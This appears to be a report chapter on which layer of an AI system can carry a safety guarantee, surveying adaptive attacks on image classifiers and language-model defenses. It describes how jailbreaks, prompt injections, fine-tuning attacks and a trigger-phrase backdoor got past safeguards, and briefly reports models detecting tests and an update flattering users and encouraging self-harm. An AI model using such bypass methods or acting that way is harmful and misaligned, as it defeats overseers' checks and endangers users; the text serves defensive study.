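# Which Layer of an AI System Should Carry a Safety Guarantee

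## What a safety guarantee is and the layers that can carry it

Large language models are computer programs that answer written requests with text or code and, when connected to the right tools, with actions on a computer. They learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

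A developer can enforce a safety property at several places in a deployed system, called layers. The developer can shape what the model knows and how it responds, make the model hard to retrain, watch its internal computations, screen the text going into and out of it, or limit who may use the system and what the system may access. Attackers differ in which layers they can reach, so a safeguard that works well against one attacker may do nothing against another.

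### The four parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a claim that a stated attacker, with stated access and a stated budget, will not cause a stated harmful outcome. It is narrower than "this model is safe," which is too vague to test. Anyone judging the guarantee also needs to know how strong the evidence for it is.

Much of this comes from computer security, where a threat model sets out the knowledge, access and resources an attacker is assumed to have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote mainly about image classifiers, but their reasoning applies more widely. They argue that a security claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A threat model lets everybody agree on what counts as a break. If a defense is claimed to withstand one kind of small change to an image, a researcher who fools it with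 a different kind has learned something useful about its limits but has not broken it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) fills in the parts of a guarantee for a hypothetical AI assistant available over the internet. The excluded outcome is expected large-scale harm above a threshold T. The attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. The budget that matters most is time. A red team, a group paid to get past the safeguards, works through a set of harmful requests while the developer records how many hours each further success takes. The developer then estimates how many novices would put in that many hours, and how much harm would follow beyond what would be expected without the assistant. A developer could meet this guarantee even if some harmful answers got out, as long as getting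 them took more effort than most novices would put in.

A budget can also be a number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, includes a test that the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the defense survives all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. OpenAI measured 99.79% resistance per query to one family of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads and meant to redirect it. At that rate, a defense would survive 100 independent attempts about 81% of the time and 1,000 attempts about 12% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent (attackers learn from failures, and they also repeat ideas that could never have worked). Still,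 an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker can make.

The strongest evidence for a safety guarantee is proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a formal proof that a system, or its output, satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Where no such proof is possible, a proven upper bound on the probability of failure would be a weaker substitute. Either is only as good as the specification and world model behind it, and it is hard to see how anyone would write "gives no meaningful help with a bioweapon" as a formula. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had contributors from 13 countries, concludes that current methods cannot give strong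 assurance of this sort about how frontier systems behave. However, it lists containment measures among the things researchers hope to verify formally. Ordinary software is a more promising subject for proof than a neural network.

The next strongest evidence is measured resistance, where an attack succeeded and somebody recorded how many hours, attempts or how much further training it took. The weakest evidence is that people looked for a break and found none. Random testing is especially poor at finding breaks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search does better, but its value depends on how well the searchers understood the defense, so serious tests use adaptive attackers, who know the defense and design the attack against it.

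### How a model comes to be, and what surrounds it

A language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple units connected in successive network layers. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The first network layer turns the input text into numbers, each later one transforms those numbers, and the last one predicts what text should follow. The intermediate numbers, called activations, are computed anew for each text using weights that stay fixed from one request to the next.

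In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For each batch of text, the training program measures the error L in the model's predictions and computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight w, how fast the error would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

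w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Information about virology enters the model through a great many such steps and ends up spread across the weights, so there is no separate virology file to delete.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way. Post-training then adjusts it with example answers and with rewards for good behavior. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is usually part of this stage. It uses the same gradient-based methods as earlier training, and anyone who obtains the weights can use them too. Further training that aims to remove a model's safeguards is called a fine-tuning attack.

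Most people use the finished model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system may also contain software that lets the model use tools, and safety classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and can block them.

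### One request through five layers

Suppose a person with an ordinary account asks a hosted assistant for help growing a dangerous pathogen.

The first obstacle is external enforcement, the limits that ordinary software and procedures impose from outside the model. In the design Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer verifies customers' identities, so a banned customer cannot easily return under another name. If the account is in good standing, the request goes to the input classifier, which can reject it before the model processes it.

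If the request gets through, the developer can still check or change the model's activations as it runs. A probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, might detect signs of a dangerous topic even where the wording looks harmless. The developer could also steer the model by editing the activations to make it more likely to decline.

The model's weights determine its answer. Refusal training may have made a refusal the most likely answer, or the model may have nothing useful to offer because its developer kept the relevant texts out of pre-training. If the model still produces a harmful answer, an output classifier can read the question and answer together and block the reply. External software then logs the incident, and after repeated offences the developer suspends or bans the account or, in egregious cases, reports the user to the police. If the person had asked an AI agent to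 carry out the plan, permissions and isolation would also have limited which files, accounts and machines the agent could access.

Gradients are involved only if the person first tries to retrain the model. A defense at the gradient layer arranges the weights so that harmful training progresses slowly or ruins the model's general abilities.

OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra with roughly this kind of stack, combining refusals, monitors around the model, and later analysis that can cut off harmful conversations. Information also passes between layers, so OpenAI can have the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI tests jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) against the bare model, so these tests measure only one layer of the stack. The company worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer because it expects that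 a would-be weapon maker would need tailored help repeatedly. The guarantee depends on this assumption about the attacker. An individual request can also look entirely innocent, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defenses against misuse must sit mainly outside the model.

### Which layers an attacker can switch off

The person in the example could try to trick every layer but could not remove any. Other attackers can remove layers. Developers offer many degrees of access, and three of them show the main differences.

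| Layer | Chat only | Fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: refusals, missing knowledge | Cannot switch off | Can wear refusals away, if the training data passes the provider's checks | Can remove refusals; must train missing knowledge in |
| Gradients: resistance to further training | Never meets it | Can push against it, but the provider runs the training | Can push against it with any data, method and number of steps |
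| Activations: probes, steering | Cannot switch off | Cannot switch off | Can leave out |
| Inputs and outputs: classifiers | Cannot switch off | Cannot switch off | Can leave out |
| External software: accounts, permissions, isolation | Cannot switch off | Cannot switch off | Can leave out |

The right-hand column describes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave out the classifier, because it is a separate program. They can leave out the permissions too, and they have no account to ban. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external safeguards "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could also run them without these safeguards, though as of December 2025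 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

Only the first two rows can therefore carry a guarantee against someone who holds the weights, and refusals are a poor candidate. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave simulated attackers full access to the weights and activations of 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened. For every model, at least one of nine attacks raised a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, an honest guarantee for open weights has to state the attacker's budget of fine-tuning and data, because a developer can promise at most that removing the safeguard will take a lot of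 them.

The difficulty of altering an open-weight model depends partly on its size. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But they add that whoever succeeds can pass the altered model on. Only one person then has to do the work, and everyone else just needs to download the result and have the hardware to run it. A guarantee that assumes an attacker with few resources is therefore weaker for open weights than it looks, because a better-resourced attacker may already have altered the model and shared it.

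Open-weight models also have to withstand attack methods invented after their release, because developers cannot patch or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A hosted system only has to hold until its developer can patch it. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its models every 24 hours using newly found jailbreaks. Developers can also withdraw a faulty update to a hosted model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

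The fine-tuning service lies in between. Customers send training data and the provider trains the model on its own machines, so the provider can screen the data, change the training procedure or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that such defenses require central control and have no equivalent once the weights are public. Screening can also fail, because attackers can craft training data that teaches harmful behavior without triggering the provider's checks.

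### Suppression and absence

The table distinguishes refusals from missing knowledge, although both reside in the weights. Suppose neither of two models will tell a user how to culture a dangerous virus. The first was pre-trained on virology papers and later trained to refuse, so it has the knowledge but doesn't reveal it. This is suppression. The second lacks the knowledge because it was never trained on those papers, which is absence.

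In a chat window, a model that knows virology but refuses to share it can be hard to tell from one that never learned it, but fine-tuning exposes the difference. An attacker only has to teach the first model to comply, using examples that need not contain any virology. To get the same answers from the second, the attacker has to find and prepare virology data and train the model on it. Against adversarial fine-tuning, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the advantage of removing harmful material from the training data at about tenfold over defences that developers add after training. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, also aims to leave the model without the knowledge. To tell whether it has done so or just suppressed the knowledge more deeply, someone has to try to train the knowledge back in and compare the effort with what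 a model that never had it would need.

The difference between suppression and absence also determines what a developer can argue in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability case, in which the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, from a control case, in which safeguards prevent a capable model from causing it. Suppression can support only a control case, and most controls are gone once the weights are open. A developer can use absence to support an inability case after also testing what the model can do when somebody retrains it.

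### Misuse and misbehavior

The attacker in a safety guarantee can be the model rather than a person. OpenAI also planned its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra around the risk that the model causes harm through an action nobody authorized. In this case, the attacker's access consists of the tools and permissions the model has been given. Identity checks and input classifiers don't help against this risk, because the customer is honest and the request is harmless. Permissions, isolation and monitoring of the model's actions still apply. For monitoring, OpenAI added a system that inspects Astra's written reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misalignment.

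Most of the published record concerns misuse, partly because misuse is easier for researchers to measure. A developer can hire people to act as the novice with $30,000 and count their hours, but nobody knows what budget to assign to a model's own tendencies. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment evaluations does not establish that Astra is reliable across settings.

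## How adaptive attackers test a defense

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, should have to stay secret. This rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, has since spread to computer security in general, where it means that designers should assume the attacker knows how their protection works.

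Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They argue that a developer may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. New random numbers that the system draws for each input meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones.

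The attacker can also study the defense at leisure, because the developer has to settle on it before anyone can attack it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore counts an attack as adaptive only if it was constructed after the developer finalized every detail of the defense. If the developer then repairs the defense, the testing starts over, since a real attacker would study the repaired version too. The developer has to show that no attack works, because a single successful one is enough to break the defense.

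### Ten detectors

Much of what researchers know about adaptive testing comes from studying image classifiers, which give pictures labels such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it.

Finding one takes the same mathematics as training, with the roles reversed. Training holds the pictures fixed and moves the weights to reduce the error L. The attacker holds the weights fixed and moves the pixel values x to increase it:

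x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∂L/∂x))

Here α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction in which each value should move. Proj keeps each value within a permitted distance ε of its value in the original picture. In one common test, ε is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attacker repeats this update a few hundred or a few thousand times.

By 2017 nobody had found a defense that reliably classified adversarial images correctly, so researchers turned to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers, using three attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The first did not know about the detector, the second knew how it had been trained but did not have the trained detector, and the third knew everything.

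One of these defenses retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra category for adversarial pictures. It caught 98.5% of the pictures made by the attacker who was unaware of it. The attacker who knew everything succeeded every time, and had to alter the pictures only about 10% more than for an undefended classifier. Five of the ten detectors gave no protection against an attacker with full knowledge, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. Keeping the trained detector secret did not help, because an attacker could train a similar one and develop the pictures on that. Pictures that fool one classifier often fool another.

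*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of several weak defenses were not significantly harder to beat than the individual defenses. Carlini and Wagner included an attacker who is unaware of the defense only to show how weak some detectors were. They later regretted not making this clear and asked other researchers to stop citing their paper as a reason to test against such an attacker.

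### Obfuscated gradients

The attack above needs a usable gradient, so it stops working if a defense spoils the gradient, even though the pictures that fool the classifier may still exist, just as close to the originals as before. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. They looked for it in nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found it in seven. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the threat models that the defenses' developers had chosen.

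Thermometer encoding is an example of a defense that failed against an adaptive attack. It replaces each brightness value with a row of on-off switches, and a brighter pixel turns more of them on, like mercury passing the marks on a thermometer. Each switch flips only when the brightness crosses its mark, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and the gradient doesn't show an attacker how to change the image. The developers knew this and designed a special attack for their own defense, but the classifier remained 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues used the real switches to compute the classifier's answer but replaced them with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the same ε.

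Randomness can hide the gradient too. Another defense randomly resized each picture and padded it with blank space before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one size was wrong for the next. Its developers dismissed an attack over many sizes as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The defense complied with Kerckhoffs's principle because its random draws were fresh each time, but the attacker only needed to know what kind of draws to expect. Very long computations cause a similar problem, because the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through them. The attackers rewrote the problem so that the gradient didn't have to pass through the long computation.

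A developer can check for signs that an attack is faulty. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot, so if the second attacker succeeds more often, something is wrong with the first one's attack. An attacker allowed to change a picture without limit should always succeed. If the success rate stalls below 100%, the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to robustness.

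*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers tested almost no defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and got around all of them with existing techniques, even though developers had tested most of them with adaptive attacks. The developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without considering what they would need to change. One of the thirteen defenses used a component that its developers had designed to destroy the gradient, although Athalye and colleagues had shown two years earlier that this gives little protection.

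The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried. However, no single attack would have worked on every defense, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated." Somebody has to read the defense, guess where it is weak, and build the attack around that guess. A failed attack is therefore hard to interpret, because it may only mean that nobody guessed correctly.

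### Defenses that held up

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. In the version by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answers to the attacked pictures. In symbols, training looks for the weights w that achieve

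min over w of E[ max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change δ to picture x that makes the error as large as possible, given the correct label y. The outer part represents the developer, who adjusts the weights to make this worst error small on average (E) over the training pictures. The main difference from training on a fixed collection of old attacks is that the attacks change as the weights change.

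Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Athalye and colleagues, attacking with the same ε of about 8 steps, measured 47%, so the claim held, although the model was right less than half the time. Mądry and colleagues had also given a reason to expect this. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around a picture and kept arriving at nearly the same error, which suggests that attacks using the gradient are unlikely to find anything much worse. This evidence falls short of proof and concerns only small changes to each pixel. Athalye and colleagues note that the training gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

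Defenses have improved since then, but slowly, despite years of work by a large research community. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Under a standard set of attacks that may change each value by only 8 steps, the most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 75.28% of pictures right, so it still fails on about a quarter of them. The defense also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, with this model getting 93.6% right compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

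The other survivor comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and build a new one around it. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. Then no change to the picture smaller than

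R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9), for instance, is the point on a standard bell curve with 90% of the area to its left. The size of a change is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the change to every color value, add up the squares and take the square root, with values running from 0 to 1.

If a classifier labels noisy copies of a picture "dog" at least 90% of the time, any other label has at most 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

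The proof works because altering the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps with the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible classifier that would still label 90% of the original cloud "dog." Even for that classifier, a change of size 0.3 can lower the share labeled "dog" only to about 75%. Another label could win only if the share fell to 50%, which would take a change of at least 0.64. The proof does not depend on how the original classifier works or how clever the attacker is, so no future attack can overturn it.

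The smoothed classifier's guarantee covers only small changes. At a distance of 0.64, it covers an attacker changing one color value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each. If the attacker changes all of the roughly 150,000 color values in a 224-by-224-pixel picture equally, it covers less than half a step each. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of pictures at a distance of 0.5, and for 12% at a distance of 3. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds of computing, and had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certificate covers only whether the label changes, so a wrong label can be certified, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.

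This seems hard to apply to dangerous requests in ordinary language. Somebody who wants help with a pathogen can rewrite the whole request, change languages or spread the question over a week, and no agreed distance covers all of these changes while leaving out innocent questions.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Adaptive testing had taken hold for image defenses, but developers of language-model defenses mostly tested against a fixed list of known jailbreaks or prompt injections, or ran someone else's attack program without adapting it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls this worse than the state of adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. Its team of 14, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defenses of four kinds.

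Prompting defenses add wording around the request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay particular attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, in case the model has lost track of it. RPO uses optimization to find wording that protects against jailbreaks.

Other developers train the model on examples of attacks, as StruQ and MetaSecAlign do against prompt injection. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks by altering the model's internal activations on harmful requests.

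Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are safety classifiers, or filters for short.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model the suspect text along with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the model does not repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the material it was reading rather than the user.

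Nasr and colleagues attacked using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and people. In each method, the attacker proposes a text, scores the result, keeps what looks promising and tries again. The gradient attack was the least reliable, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and the team used it only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model without safety training made five attempts in each of 32 sessions, and its weights were updated according to the scores. In the automated search, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded them, with a limit of 800 queries per case. For the human attack, more than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

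The table gives the main automated results. The prompt-injection tests mostly used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading text that contains planted instructions. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Defense | Kind | Success of fixed or earlier attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | about 1% | above 95% |
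| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 4% | above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | near 0% | bypassed in every case |
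| MELON | Secret knowledge | 23% | 76%; 95% with full knowledge |

These figures depend heavily on the underlying model. The filters were tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro and MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, while the low starting rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching come from tests on MetaSecAlign, which is itself a hardened model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, and the typical successful search took 14 queries with it and 13 without. Spotlighting added almost no protection there, so the 1% rate on MetaSecAlign is mostly due to that model.

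The lesson from image classifiers also applies to the trained defenses. Their developers trained them on a collection of attack examples prepared in advance, whereas Mądry and colleagues generated new attacks against the network as it changed. Nasr and colleagues think this is why the defenses' training did not carry over to attacks outside the collection.

Filters failed because a filter is another neural network, and an attacker can look for text that gets past it and still works on the model. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of legitimate text. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters but already had this problem. With PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defense.

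The attack on MELON is the study's closest test of Kerckhoffs's principle. Without any knowledge of the defense, the search succeeded 76% of the time because it sometimes happened to find text that triggered the unwanted action only in the real run. Once the attacker had the paper and the implementation details, the search could deliberately target text that behaved differently in the two runs. It found such text quickly, and success rose by 19 percentage points to 95%. The attack on Data Sentinel passed the check without stealing the key, by presenting the new task as a redefinition of the old one.

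### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared the contest with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them. The human participants collectively succeeded in all 29, and needed fewer queries. The comparison is not quite fair, since hundreds of people took part and the search got a single run per scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

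The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them which defense was in place, or whether there was one, so they adapted to what they saw rather than to the defense's design. *PIPETTE* (2026), a later study of prompt injection, calls an attack "defense-adaptive" if somebody designed it around a known defense and "iterative-adaptive" if it changes from one attempt to the next. Keeping a defense secret gives a developer some protection from defense-adaptive attacks but none from iterative-adaptive ones.

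Most submissions in the contest failed, even in scenarios that someone eventually broke. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded with no defense, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. That is a large difference in the effort an attack required, and it would be missed by checking only whether anyone eventually succeeded. But the contest was not a controlled experiment. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More probably, different people attacked the two versions and put in different amounts of effort.

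### What the success rates can be used for

The defenses in the table faced different attacks, on different models and benchmarks, with different criteria for success, so the table doesn't rank them. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a chosen phrase, while an attack on an AgentDojo defense succeeded if the agent carried out a planted instruction. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, and they say the numbers are not necessarily comparable.

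The team also deliberately gave the attackers generous resources. They tested whether a defense could be broken at all and did not measure how hard it was to break. They argue that if a cluster of commodity hardware can beat a defense in a day, the defense lacks the kind of security that cryptographers get from problems no computer can solve. That standard is reasonable for a claim that a defense stops attacks in general. It is less helpful for judging a guarantee like the one Clymer and colleagues describe, which a defense can support even if it fails this test, provided that breaking it takes a novice long enough.

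For the AgentDojo defenses, the typical successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defense and the model. A patient person could make that many in an afternoon, and a program could make them much faster. However, the search attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Most real attackers would not get these scores, and a company that suspends accounts after repeated suspicious requests might not let them make 100 attempts.

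Some combinations of model and defense held up better than the headline figures suggest. The search attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases with no added defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger attack budget would have produced high rates against these combinations too. They may well be right, given how the other defenses fared, but they did not test this prediction.

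The study also left out defenses in which an agent settles on its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Planted instructions cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defenses suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do next. The study therefore shows how hard it is to make a model or a classifier resist hostile text, but its results do not extend to software that keeps hostile text away from the agent's decision.

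Some defense papers since then have used harsher tests. *AttriGuard* (2026) gave its attacker a written description of the defense, reports of which actions it had blocked, and 200 attempts per case. That number is reasonable, since Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Jain, Hartmann and Li show how much repeated attempts matter in *Adaptive Adversaries*, where they let an attacking model change its approach after each reply. On its first turn, the model succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, so a one-turn test would have passed nearly any defense.

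*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) attributes this to the attacker learning something from every failed attempt while the typical defense doesn't change. In its own tests on HarmBench, two adaptive jailbreak attacks defeated both fixed defenses they faced. It proposes a defense that updates its security policy as attacks come in. In November 2026, *PIPETTE* still listed genetic search, the kind of automated search that Nasr and colleagues had used, as the attack with the highest success rates against recent prompt-injection defenses.

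## Weights: refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training and unlearning both change a model's weights after pre-training, when the model has already learned any dangerous material in its training texts. If unlearning worked fully, even a jailbroken model could not provide dangerous information.

### How refusal training changes a model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the request and the answer so far. In the simplest kind of refusal training, people write refusals to harmful requests and the training program adjusts the weights to minimize

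−log P(r | x)

where x is the request and r is the refusal. The quantity falls as the refusal becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers and the training program rewards the kind that people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

All of these methods reward a change in behavior without constraining how the weights produce it. The dangerous knowledge can therefore remain in the weights, as long as the model doesn't use it.

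### What it cost to remove refusals in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful instructions, covering uses that the two companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

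The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used only the access available to any paying customer, who could upload training examples and choose how many times the model trained on them. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the model's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's weights are public, and fine-tuning it on ten examples for five gradient steps raised its rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. Fifty examples raised it to 80.3%. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become willing to help with harmful requests in general.

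OpenAI screened its customers' training data, but the screening did not stop these attacks. A better screen might have caught the team's largest harmful set, since a GPT-4 grader flagged all 100 of its examples. However, the team also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, and fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%. Neither the GPT-4 grader nor any of the moderation tools the team tried flagged those ten examples.

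Customers can also weaken refusals unintentionally through fine-tuning. After one pass of training on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing refusals into the customer's data helped, but did not restore the original safety. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 refusals to Alpaca still left the model's rate at 22.1%.

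A provider could also test each model after fine-tuning and withhold any that fail. Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker might evade such a test by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the phrase and 63.3% with it.

### Why so little training was enough

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize." To test the effect of these openings, they made base models, which have had no refusal training, start their answers the same way. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time without a required opening and 2.1% of the time when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot."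 For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow an apology like that, so refusal training can succeed just by making the apology likely.

To find out how far into an answer the effect of refusal training extends, researchers compared each trained model with its base model at every position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

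The probability of a whole harmful answer h is a product, with one factor for each token:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × P(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

If training reduces the first factor to nearly zero, the product is nearly zero even if the other factors stay the same. The usual training methods provide little incentive to reduce those other factors. People who write example answers don't start with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. RLHF grades the model's own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings to penalize.

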